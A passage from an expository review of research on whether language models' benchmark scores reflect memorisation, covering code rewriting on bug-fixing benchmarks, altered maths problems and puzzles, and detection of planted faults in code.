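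The effect on individual bugs was sometimes much larger than these averages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed one bug in all ten attempts at the original version and in none of the ten at the rewritten one. In the thesis, de Koning counted 18 cases on Defects4J where one of the three models did significantly worse on a rewritten bug and four where it did significantly better.

The same transformations had no consistent effect on GitBug-Java, a newer collection of bugs from January to October 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did 0.3 and 1.8 points better on the rewritten versions, and GPT-4o-mini did 8.7 points worse. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the models could solve only 37, 17 and 15 of the bugs, respectively. Some of the bugs may have been in the training data, which extend to October or November 2023 for all three models, but the models probably know them less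 well because they are newer and less widely copied.

The change most consistently linked to failure in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o was the nested `else if`. Renaming mattered mainly when combined with changes of form and rarely hurt by itself, though Gemma 2 was sensitive to new variable names alone. This seems at odds with the results on whole repositories, but the two experiments renamed code in different ways. De Koning and colleagues used synonyms, which keep most of a name's meaning, and gave their models the faulty function directly. SchrodingerRepo often used unrelated words, and its agents needed names to navigate hundreds of files.

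### Do models lose more on familiar code?

If rewriting lowers scores by disrupting memory, scores should fall most on code the model knows well. De Koning and colleagues estimated familiarity from negative log-likelihood. For each token (a small unit of text that the model processes), this is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, it is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. A low average over a file suggests that the model knows the file well.

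The researchers computed this average for the original file containing each bug. They could do so only for the four open models, because the calculation needs token probabilities that the makers of GPT-4o and Claude don't provide. For each model, they then ranked the bugs by this average and divided them into five groups. In all four models, the group with the most predictable code showed the largest average fall.

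For the more predictable half of the bugs, they also calculated the rank correlation between negative log-likelihood and the change in success rate. A positive value means that success fell less on code that was harder to predict, and 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlations were 0.30 for Gemma 2, 0.17 for Llama 3.1, 0.22 for Mistral and 0.40 for StarCoder2, though the StarCoder2 result was not statistically significant. The thesis, which used a slightly different set of bugs, had found a significant correlation only for Gemma 2.

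For Gemma 2, many of the most predictable bugs came from the Lang and Math projects, where its success rate also fell sharply. Projects that had been in Defects4J since version 1.2 tended to have more predictable code and larger drops in success rate than those added later, as one would expect if the earlier projects had appeared more often in the models' training data.

Three of the four models also had larger falls on the code they predicted worst. Recall can't easily explain this, since the models seem least likely to have memorised these files. De Koning and colleagues attribute it to brittleness, meaning that a change in the code's form easily causes errors when a model's predictions are already uncertain. The same transformations may therefore disrupt recall on some bugs and expose brittleness on others, and an average over the whole benchmark mixes the two effects.

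Predictable code is also only indirect evidence of a memorised fix, because a model may have learned a file's code well without having learned the fix. Files that are predictable only because their style is common may have bugs that are easier to fix, so scores on them start higher and can fall further. The largest falls did occur among bugs that the models had originally solved in at least 70% of attempts.

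### A correct fix with the wrong explanation

A bug known as Lang-43 gives a closer view of what recall might look like. It comes from Apache Commons Lang, a Java library that first appeared in 2002 and is now in use in a great many projects. One of its functions copies quoted text out of a template, using a variable called `pos` to keep track of how far it has read. When it met an escaped quotation mark, the function copied the mark but didn't move `pos` forward. The code that called it then found the same mark again, and the cycle continued until the program ran out of memory. The repair takes one line:

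```
if (escapingOn && c[start] == QUOTE) {
    next(pos);    // the missing line
    return appendTo == null ? null : appendTo.append(QUOTE);
}
```

In the thesis, de Koning examined 20 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to fix a faulty function, ten on the original and ten on a rewritten version with new names, a `while` loop and some swapped comparisons. The model passed the tests seven times on the original and never on the rewritten version. In all 20 attempts it wrongly blamed a loop further down, and in only one did it also mention the real fault. Even so, in six attempts on the original it added the missing step to the faulty `if` statement without giving a reason. In the rewritten version it changed those lines only once, and the patch didn't work.

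De Koning takes the unexplained edits as a clear sign of memorisation, but a correct patch with a wrong diagnosis is not conclusive, because a model's written explanation does not always reflect how it produced its code. The model could also have copied the step from a very similar `return` statement elsewhere in the function, which already has `next(pos)` in front of it. But the rewritten function contains the same pair of lines under new names, and the model didn't make the edit there. Recall triggered by the familiar version is therefore the better explanation for this bug. This doesn't show that recall explains most of the other falls, since de Koning chose Lang-43 for close study because the difference was so large.

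### Rewrites that add work

Even a tiny rewrite can make it harder for a model to predict a program's output. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, on CRUXEval, a benchmark for this task, and on translating three sets of programs from Python into Java. They made five kinds of change: renaming variables to `var1`, `var2` and so on, renaming them to random strings, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, adding conditions that are always true, and "constant unfolding", which replaces a number with an equivalent expression, such as 5 with 7 − 2.

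Renaming made little difference to most models. With numbered variables, DeepSeek V3 fell from 65.8% to 63.9% on CRUXEval and GPT-4o mini from 53.6% to 51.8%, while both scored two points higher on CodeNet, one of the translation sets. StarCoder2 15B was an exception, dropping from 33.1% to 12.4% on CRUXEval. Constant unfolding did far more damage, lowering the CRUXEval scores of both DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini by 19 points. Combining several changes lowered scores even further. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 16.1% on CodeNet.

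These large falls are not a good measure of memorisation, because anyone predicting an output by hand must get every added sum right. Guan and colleagues also compare the results with a single original score for all 800 CRUXEval programs, although only 455 contained a constant that could be unfolded and only 306 had a `for` loop to convert. If those programs were harder to begin with, part of the apparent fall was not caused by the rewriting.

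That flaw matters less on CodeNet, where 169 of the 200 programs had constants to unfold. GPT-4o mini's score still fell there from 90.2% to 72.5%. A model can translate the added sums without working them out, but the clutter may distract it. In one example from another translation set, DeepSeek V3 accounted for the difference in how Python and Java handle remainders of negative numbers, but failed to do so after constant unfolding.

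Even when renaming changed a model's answer, the model may not have memorised the original. In one CRUXEval task, a function returned the first item of an argument called `lists`, and GPT-4o mini correctly predicted a list of numbers. When the argument was renamed `var1`, GPT-4o mini predicted a single number, while DeepSeek V3 was right both times. Guan and colleagues suggest that contamination may have helped GPT-4o mini with the original. But the name `lists` also hints at the data type, and a model could use that hint in a program it had never seen.

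Guan and colleagues also tested more directly whether rewriting disrupts recall, by deliberately contaminating a small model. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on CRUXEval for 20 passes through the data, which roughly tripled its score on the original programs. The training helped less on programs with several changes combined, and it made almost no difference when those changes were exchanged loops, unfolded constants and random names. Rewriting can therefore remove most of the advantage a model gains from memorising a benchmark. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the other models' drop in scores was due to memorisation, because nobody knows what those models would have scored without contamination.

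### Newer models

More recent and more capable models have not become immune to rewriting, but how much they lose varies enormously with the type of rewrite.

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest losses. It tested 13 model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on 16 security puzzles in which the agent has to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a Python program. The models solved 98.0% of the original puzzles and 97.3% after the researchers renamed every variable, function and class. Adding misleading comments left the figure at 97.0%. Success fell substantially only when the researchers inserted redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments together, which lowered it to 64.0%, or 55.7% with renaming as well.

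Most failures happened because the agents ran out of tokens; they were seldom misled into a wrong answer. Across the whole experiment, which also included much heavier scrambling of the code, 97.9% of failed runs had reached a token limit, and only 1.1% had submitted three wrong flags. The puzzles were also easy for these models, because Honarvar and colleagues had chosen ones that strong models could already solve. In three of them, running the supplied program was nearly enough to find the answer. The near-perfect result for renaming may not extend to large repositories, where names help an agent decide which of many files to open.

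*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger falls on SWE-bench Verified. The average score for eight models dropped from 66.8% to 49.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 75.2% to 63.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 70.6% to 54.4% and GPT-5 from 65.0% to 49.0%. The researchers deliberately made the programs harder to investigate without changing how they behaved. They routed imports through chains of four extra files, moved constants into separate data files, and surrounded the file that needed fixing with slightly altered copies as decoys. Agents had to open 13.2 files on average instead of 4.8.

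A model with no memory of the benchmark would probably do worse under these conditions too, so the falls are weak evidence of contamination. The study is more informative about how agents solve the original tasks. GPT-5 inspected only one file in over half of the issues it resolved. Li and colleagues also cite research in which advanced models named the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy without seeing how the repository was organised. The models may have remembered the repositories, or the issue descriptions may have made the location obvious.

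Rewriting code also lowers the scores of the newest models. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested agents using models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The agents found security flaws in 32.8% of attempts on original code and 20.4% on rewritten code, although a few rewrites raised the success rate.

Smaller, more ordinary edits have milder effects. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 54 issues from SWE-bench Verified and a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. They ran each model with two scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and return the results. Agents tried each original issue 20 times and each of its 20 rewritten versions once. Repeating the original matters because an agent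 that fails on a rewritten issue might also have failed on a second try at the original.

Across the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the largest average fall was 6.7 points, and the fall was statistically significant in only six. A few issues accounted for most of the decline. The edits affected about 7% of the code and renamed only local variables, not files, classes or functions, whose names seem to have mattered most in SchrodingerRepo. Some edits added decoys, such as an unused method with a name taken from the issue. When there were too many decoys, agents often noticed that something was wrong and restored the original repository, so the researchers limited their number. Even where the success rate held steady, the cost of a run could rise by as much as 22.9%.

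No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen was among the least affected models with a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, and the most affected with another scaffold, OpenCode. Its training data were the same in both cases, so a difference in contamination can't explain the change. How far a score falls after rewriting depends partly on the tools the model uses to access the code, and an experimenter who tests only one scaffold could mistake that effect for a property of the model.

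## What happens when a change alters the correct answer?

A model's mistakes are easier to interpret when a change alters the correct answer. If a model fails on a task that was only reworded, it may have lost its cue to a stored answer or it may be confused, and its wrong answer rarely shows which. But if the correct answer changes from 12 to 20 and the model still gives 12, it has probably carried something over from the original task.

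Researchers have mostly tested changes that alter the correct answer on mathematics problems and puzzles. By late 2024, the best reasoning models no longer lost points when only the numbers in a competition problem changed. Small edits that make the usual method fail lowered scores much more. Some models gave the old solution to a famous puzzle after an edit had made it trivial. A 2026 study found similar mistakes in most of the recent models it tested.

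### One problem, two kinds of change

In one competition problem that Huang and colleagues altered, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten. Ten of these are consecutive trios, because each person is in the middle of exactly one. The answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

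If there are twelve people instead, the same method works. There are 220 ways to pick three people, and 12 of those trios are consecutive, so the answer is 12/220, or 3/55.

Huang and colleagues made a subtler change. They kept the ten people but had the chosen three give presentations in a specific order, and asked for the probability that the second presenter was sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still be sitting together, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time. The correct answer falls to 1/36, but a model that uses the old method still gets 1/12.

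The last row of the table combines the two changes.

| Version | Answer recall | Procedure recall | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people (original) | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Twelve people | 1/12 | 3/55 | 3/55 |
| Ten people, presenting in order | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/36 |
| Twelve people, presenting in order | 1/12 | 3/55 | 1/55 |

If only the number of people changes, a model that memorised the answer will get the puzzle wrong, but one that memorised the method will still get it right. If only the order changes, both will give the same wrong answer, so the test can't show which one was memorised. If both change, a model that memorised the answer, one that memorised the method and one that understands the puzzle will each give a different answer.

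Huang and colleagues gave the third version to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times, and it answered correctly ten times. In three of the ten failures, it worked out that the three people had to sit together but overlooked the order and answered 1/12. A careless person could make the same mistake without having seen the original, so one answer that matches the original's doesn't prove recall. A match is even weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, because once the correct answer has flipped, every wrong answer matches the old one.

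### When only the numbers change

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, is the best-known early experiment of this kind. They turned questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, into 100 templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template can generate many variants, each with its own answer. Models scored lower on the variants, though researchers dispute how much of the fall was due to chance. The largest falls, of up to 65%, came from adding an irrelevant statement, which doesn't change the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

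Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, automated the process. They represented each GSM8K question as a short Python program, changed the program, and ran it to get the new answer. Their variants belong to a hierarchy with three levels:

- Level 1 is the original question.
- Level 2 changes the numbers or adds irrelevant information, and the original method still works.
- Level 3 adds a statement that revises the question, for example by overriding a number given earlier.

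Most models scored about 95% on the originals, and nearly all of them lost around 10 points when only the numbers changed. Some of this loss is unrelated to recall, because randomly chosen numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and about 3% of the changed questions that the researchers checked by hand were unclear or had a wrong answer key.

Level 3 questions lowered scores much further. They usually need one more calculation step, but the extra step can't explain the whole fall, because models did worse on Level 3 questions with three steps than on original questions with seven. The models may have been following the familiar solution and ignoring the revision. They might also be bad at handling revisions in any question, even one they had never seen.

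Xu and colleagues also altered programs from CRUXEval, the benchmark in which a model predicts a program's output. They replaced an operator with its inverse, changed a constant or swapped the branches of a condition, much as ordinary mutation operators do. Each edit could be applied to only some of the programs, so they compared each set of changed programs with its own originals, which Guan and colleagues had not done.

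This mattered most for edits to text strings, which were possible in only 30% of the programs. Those programs were harder than average even before the edit, but scores still fell on the matched programs. Xu and colleagues see this drop as a particularly strong sign of memorisation, because the edits barely changed a program's length or running time. That argument is weaker for the string edits, which replaced readable text with random characters that may be harder for a model to process.

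Huang and colleagues' problems offer a more direct check on recall. They come from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with a training split, which developers may use to train their models, and a test split, which they are supposed to leave alone. If recall inflates scores, changing the numbers should do more harm on the training problems. For several models it did:

| Model | Training problems, original and changed | Test problems, original and changed |
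|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3% and 7.3% | 5.2% and 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% and 35.4% | 24.3% and 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% and 61.0% | 64.3% and 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% and 57.3% | 67.0% and 60.0% |

When the numbers in the problems were changed, MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, lost more than three quarters of its score on the training problems and nothing on the test problems. Evidently, much of what it had learned about the training problems was useless for the changed versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost slightly more on the test problems than on the training problems, which doesn't fit this pattern. Either it had seen the test problems too, or something other than reliance on recall lowered its score.

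The overall scores of OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, both from September 2024, did not fall when the numbers changed. Huang and colleagues contrast their results with a study from earlier in 2024, in which the scores of models no stronger than GPT-4 fell by 58% to 80% on a similar test.

The strongest models of early 2025 mostly held up when university-level mathematics problems were changed, but they still lost some accuracy. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) turns 100 problems, including integrals, limits and differential equations, into more than 35,000 variants. One of the original problems is a limit equal to e^(1/4). Adding the constants A, B and C changes the answer to A·e^(C/4), and replacing them with 17, 91 and 57 changes it to 17·e^(57/4), but the method for solving the problem stays the same. Other variants keep the original answer but insert complicated expressions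 that equal 1, such as sin²x + cos²x.

Without running code, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 solved 94% or 95% of the originals and about 78% of the whole collection, so they kept more than four fifths of their original scores. GPT-4.1 kept 62% of its score (falling from 79% to 48.9%) and GPT-4o kept 42% (falling from 40% to 16.8%). Shalyt and colleagues suggest that the three strongest models may generalise in a way the others do not.

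Even the 16 points that these three lost are poor evidence of recall. Shalyt and colleagues also tested SymPy, a computer algebra program with no training data, on the same problems. Its success rate fell from 100% on the originals to 39.2% on the variants. The 100% is partly an artefact, because the researchers had used such programs to check the originals. But the result still shows that the variants are harder for a solver that can't have memorised anything.

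Shalyt and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt to test how much a known answer helps. GPT-4o gained 27 points on variants that were mathematically identical to the original because every added constant was 1, but only 5.1 points on more heavily altered variants. Memorising the originals would therefore probably help a model little on most of the benchmark.

### When the old method stops working

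To detect procedure recall, Huang and colleagues used their 279 altered problems in which the original method fails. The 12 doctoral students who wrote them raised the degree of a polynomial, removed a symmetry, or made a number so large that listing the cases was no longer practical. They changed as few words as possible and always changed the answer. For nearly every altered problem, a search for the most similar original returned the one it came from. The researchers did not let models run code, because a brute-force search would have solved many of the problems.

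| Model | Original | Old method works | Old method fails | Wrong answers that repeat the old one (old method fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% | 11 of 121 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
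| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |

Every model lost many points on problems where the old method no longer worked. These problems also need harder mathematics, so the errors are more informative than the scores.

Only 15% of o1-mini's errors repeated the original answer, and for most models the share was under 10%. These repeats do not look like simple answer recall. A model reciting stored answers should also have done so on the problems where the old method still worked, since they looked just as familiar, but none of o1-mini's 14 wrong answers there matched the original. More likely, o1-mini sometimes overlooked the new condition and solved the original problem again. The written solutions support this, since only one response, from a small model, copied its solution to the original problem word for word.

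Counting repeats of the original answer misses other kinds of carry-over. One original problem asked for all integers that satisfy an equation, and the only one was 5. The altered version changed the equation and asked for the smallest solution, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, as the original question would have required.

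Huang and colleagues therefore read some of the errors by hand, choosing problems where the model had solved the original or the version that kept the old method. From 20 such cases, they estimated that recall caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They attributed an error to recall if the model assumed that the original conditions still held, or used the original technique without checking that it was still suitable. With samples this small, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%.

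Huang and colleagues predicted that recall would become the next bottleneck. It accounts for a larger share of errors in o1-mini, the stronger model, because o1-mini made far fewer errors of other kinds. It failed 56 altered problems after solving an easier version, against 115 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the samples are representative, recall caused about 22 failures for o1-mini and 29 for Claude, out of 279 problems. Those 22 failures are 8% of the problems and account for roughly half of the fall in o1-mini's score.

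In another experiment, Huang and colleagues gave models the original problem and its solution before asking the altered one. When the old method still worked, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58.4% to 83.2%. When the old method no longer worked, the original solution could help or mislead. It gave o1-mini no net gain, as the model solved 24 problems it had previously failed but failed 24 it had previously solved. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since the model didn't always give the same answer to the same problem.

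### Changing a familiar puzzle

Easier problems avoid much of the uncertainty about difficulty. For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected simple problems and puzzles in Chinese, mostly at elementary school level, and changed one condition in each. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the changed version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. A model that still divides 300 by 130 has not accounted for the change.

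On 158 pairs of text problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% on the originals and 22.7% on the changed versions, while OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%. The average fall across all the models was 52 percentage points. Extended reasoning didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25.1% on the changed problems with it and 26.8% without it.

A model might reasonably treat such a small change as a typing error and answer the original question. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally. Scores on the changed problems rose to 41.0% for o1 but only to 26.3% for DeepSeek-R1, and on average were still 46.9 points below the original scores. Mistaking changes for typing errors therefore explains some of the fall, at least for o1, but not most of it.

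The results are also harder to interpret because 32 of the changed problems have no solution. Models may be reluctant to say so for reasons unrelated to recall, such as training that rewards them for always giving an answer. But a model that failed all 32 and solved all the others would still have scored 80%. Yan and colleagues also chose originals that leading models could already solve, which makes the falls in score look a little larger than they would with randomly chosen problems.

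Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made famous puzzles easier. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour, though proving it takes some ingenuity. Malek and colleagues changed the number of purple chameleons to 15, which makes it possible, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

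The researchers did this to 97 puzzles and had people examine the models' solutions. The last column of the table counts wrong answers whose solution almost exactly matched the original puzzle's.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Wrong, with the old solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 40 of 97 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 31 of 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 14 of 97 |
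| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 22 of 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 20 of 97 |

This is much stronger evidence of recall than the drops in competition mathematics scores, because the changed puzzles are easier than the originals. More than half of the mistakes made by o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the old solution. Some correct answers also relied on recall. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes by adapting the old impossibility argument, but it never described the simple pairing.

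For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also put the easy version in a new setting, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans. The logic was the same, but all nine models they tested scored higher. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. These models could solve some of the easy problems but failed when they looked like a famous puzzle. Disguising the task raised scores here, whereas it would lower them on an unchanged benchmark if models were recalling the answers.

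### Have newer models closed the gap?

The best models now do as well on competition problems where only the numbers have changed as they do on the originals. Many of the published scores for edits that make the original method fail are too old to describe current models. The newest model that Huang and colleagues tested dates from December 2024, and Yan and colleagues' results stop in early 2025.

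Results on the trivial puzzles are mixed for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. On the subset of 64, it scored 73% on the originals and 75% on the easy versions, so the gap had disappeared. On all 97, which people marked by hand, it scored 87.6% on the originals and 74.2% on the easy versions, so a gap of 13 points remained. The two comparisons must come from different runs or different marking, since o3 failed about 17 originals in the subset but only 12 in the full set.

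More recently, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

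The models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred people averaged 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions, so the altered versions aren't inherently harder. Of the models' wrong answers to the altered versions, 90.8% assumed a trick that wasn't there. The wording may have contributed, since a question such as "How is that possible?" implies that something needs explaining, but people made fewer errors with the same wording.

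Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorised each riddle, by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43, where 1 would mean no relationship) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). General ability can't easily explain this, because it should help with both versions. Recall would produce this reversal, because the stored solution to the original riddle is wrong for the altered one.

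All nine models did significantly worse on the altered versions, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, averaging 91% across both kinds of question. It usually recognised when no trick was needed, while every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered versions. The models answered without extended reasoning, which gave them little chance to detect the change. Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models generally did better on the trivial puzzles, so extended reasoning might also help the 2026 models on the altered riddles.

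## Can models detect faults planted in code?

Planting a small fault in a program is like altering a condition in a famous puzzle. Nearly everything looks familiar, but the familiar solution no longer fits. A model asked to find the fault acts as the test suite, and it kills the mutant by detecting the fault.

Models have become much better at detecting planted faults. GPT-3.5 missed about two thirds of them in an experiment published in 2024. By October 2026, current models were finding more than 96% of the faults in short programs, even after researchers had rewritten the surrounding code. Writing tests that would catch unknown faults is still hard, and the tests written by the best of six recent coding agents caught only 55.5% of them.

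### Comparing code with its description

In Mutation-based Consistency Testing, Li and Shin asked models whether mutated programs still matched their descriptions. One description, for example, calls for a program that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The correct program subtracts one number from the other, so a mutant that multiplies them no longer matches the description.

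Li and Shin used HumanEval-X, which extends 164 short Python problems to six programming languages. They generated 38,018 mutants and sampled 2,400 of them, 100 for each combination of language and operator. The table shows the percentage that each model recognised as mismatches.

| Mutation | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an arithmetic operator | `a + b` becomes `a - b` | 38.7% | 90.3% |
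| Replace a constant | `10` becomes `9` | 20.7% | 84.0% |
| Replace a comparison | `a < b` becomes `a >= b` | 25.7% | 81.5% |
| Delete a statement | one line disappears | 51.3% | 85.2% |

Random guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-3.5, which averaged 33%, was leaning towards the answer "match". Its low scores were a poor measure of its ability to read code. When Li and Shin added one worked example to the prompt, its average rose to 85%, about the same as GPT-4's without the example.

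The example may have shown the models how strict the comparison should be, since one example can hardly teach a model to read programs. It may also have made them more likely to report a mismatch, because the example was a mismatch. The models also had to reply with a single digit, which left them no room to work through the program first.

### Finding the faulty line

Haroon and colleagues set models the harder task of naming the faulty line, and checked whether they could still find the fault after irrelevant changes to the program. Changing comments or variable names doesn't affect a test suite's results, because the suite only runs the code. A model also reads the comments and names, so changing them may make it miss a fault it had found before.

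The researchers started with 637 Python and 670 Java programs of at least 50 lines, each with a written specification. They planted four kinds of fault: a loop that runs one step too many or too few, a premature `return`, a swapped logical operator and a swapped arithmetic operator. Ten models received the specification and the faulty program. If a model found the fault, the researchers edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again, with no record of its earlier answer. They used four kinds of edit and two combinations of them, at different places and strengths. The experiment included 750,013 tasks in total.

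Haroon and colleagues dropped any fault that none of the ten models could find, because the specification might have been too vague to show what was wrong. The remaining faults were still hard to find. Before any edits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 32% to 59% of the Python faults, depending on the kind of fault, and Llama 3.1 8B found 9% to 16%.

After the edits, the models missed 78% of the faults they had previously located. Misleading variable names had the least effect. On average, the models still found 29.0% of faults with those, 25.6% with misleading comments and 20.4% with dead code, meaning code that never runs or has no effect. Reordering the functions in the Java programs alone lowered accuracy by 83%. In one car simulation, the fault was in the line that updates the car's vertical position, but the model blamed a logging call in dead code.

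The position of the fault also mattered. Although the researchers planted faults throughout the programs, 56% of those the models located were in the first quarter and only 6% in the last. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the models were recalling memorised solutions. A more likely explanation is that they handled the later parts of a long program less well.

The edits can't account for the whole 78%. A model that finds a fault only some of the time will miss it on some second attempts even without the edits, and Haroon and colleagues report no second attempt on the unedited programs. In Python, a single edit brought the average down to 42.9%, while applying the edit eight times brought it down only to 29.3%. Some of the edits were also partly relevant, since a careful programmer might believe a misleading comment.

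### Nearly perfect scores on short programs

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, found almost no such losses in newer models. They planted 610 single-line faults in 144 solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and rewrote each faulty program in up to five ways.

They also tested every pair of programs. The rewritten correct program had to pass all the tests, the rewritten faulty program had to fail at the same point as before, and restoring the original expression had to repair it. These checks show that the fault is real and that the answer key gives its correct location. Haroon and colleagues' filter could show only that some model had given the expected line.

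The table gives the percentage of faults that each model located. In the first two columns of results, the models could only read the code. In the last column, they could also run it, and the prompt encouraged them to use a debugger, a tool for running a program one step at a time.

| Model | Original programs | Rewritten programs | Rewritten programs, with debugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
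| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.8% |

Single-letter variable names made almost no difference, and neither did dead code and distracting comments, even though they typically made a program five times as long. The two weaker models lost more, up to 3.8 points, when the rewriting restructured loops and put conditions into double negatives, such as "not (not (x > 0))".

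In about 70% of the new errors on these programs, the models flagged a double negative as the bug, although double negatives made up less than 8% of the lines. The mistake is understandable because the prompt stated that the program contained one injected bug, and some of the planted faults did consist of an added or missing negation. The gap almost disappeared when the models could run the program, because running it shows that the double negative is harmless. Daxerer and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether new errors cluster on a particular construction before attributing a fall in score to unfamiliar code.

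The marking rule also affected how far scores fell. Rewriting often splits one statement across several lines, and Daxerer and colleagues accepted any line of the faulty statement. Requiring the exact line would have increased GPT-6 Luna's loss from 1.5 points to 8.8. That would have been unfair, because 133 of 135 audited answers that named a neighbouring line of the statement included an explanation that identified the planted fault.

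Daxerer and colleagues suggest three reasons why Haroon and colleagues found much larger losses. The earlier experiment retested only faults that a model had already found, its programs averaged 250 lines, and most of its models were older. The LeetCode solutions had a median of only 19 lines even for the hardest problems, so these results don't show how well current models would do on programs of 250 lines.

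The near-perfect scores could also reflect memorised solutions. The problems were public before July 2024 and come from a dataset intended for training code models. Rewriting the program left the problem description unchanged, so a model could still recognise the problem and recall the usual solution.

### Describing what the code does

Remembering the correct program can help a model find a fault, but it misleads the model when the task is to describe what the faulty program does.

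In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain a program in plain English before and after a mutation. They did not tell the models that anything might be wrong. A mutant counted as detected if human judges could identify the change by comparing the two explanations alone.

The experiment began with 12 Python programs, largely written by GPT-4, and 324 mutants of them. GPT-4's explanations reflected 76.5% of the changes in single-function programs. This fell to 33.3% for programs with one class (a bundle of data and functions), 28.4% for those with several classes, and 17.3% for those that also ran several tasks at once. The median program length was 60 lines for detected mutants and 116 for missed ones. The position of the fault made no significant difference, unlike in Haroon and colleagues' experiment.

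Some misses were not errors, because the explanation was too general to mention the changed detail and was true of both versions. The prompt didn't require that much detail, so these misses may reflect weak instructions more than poor reading.

Other explanations described steps that the program no longer performed. In one mutant of merge sort, a standard sorting method, the researchers had deleted a line that moves an index forward, but GPT-4 still wrote that the index moves forward. In another program, a mutation made the code multiply two numbers where the usual algorithm divides them, and GPT-4 still described a division. These errors resemble the old solutions that models gave to altered puzzles, because GPT-4 described the standard algorithm instead of the code it was given.

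A false description can come from a misleading label in the code rather than from memory. One program originally printed customers' names and wallet balances. The mutant printed the contents of their shopping carts instead but kept the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 reported that the mutant printed wallet balances. A hurried human reader could make the same mistake.

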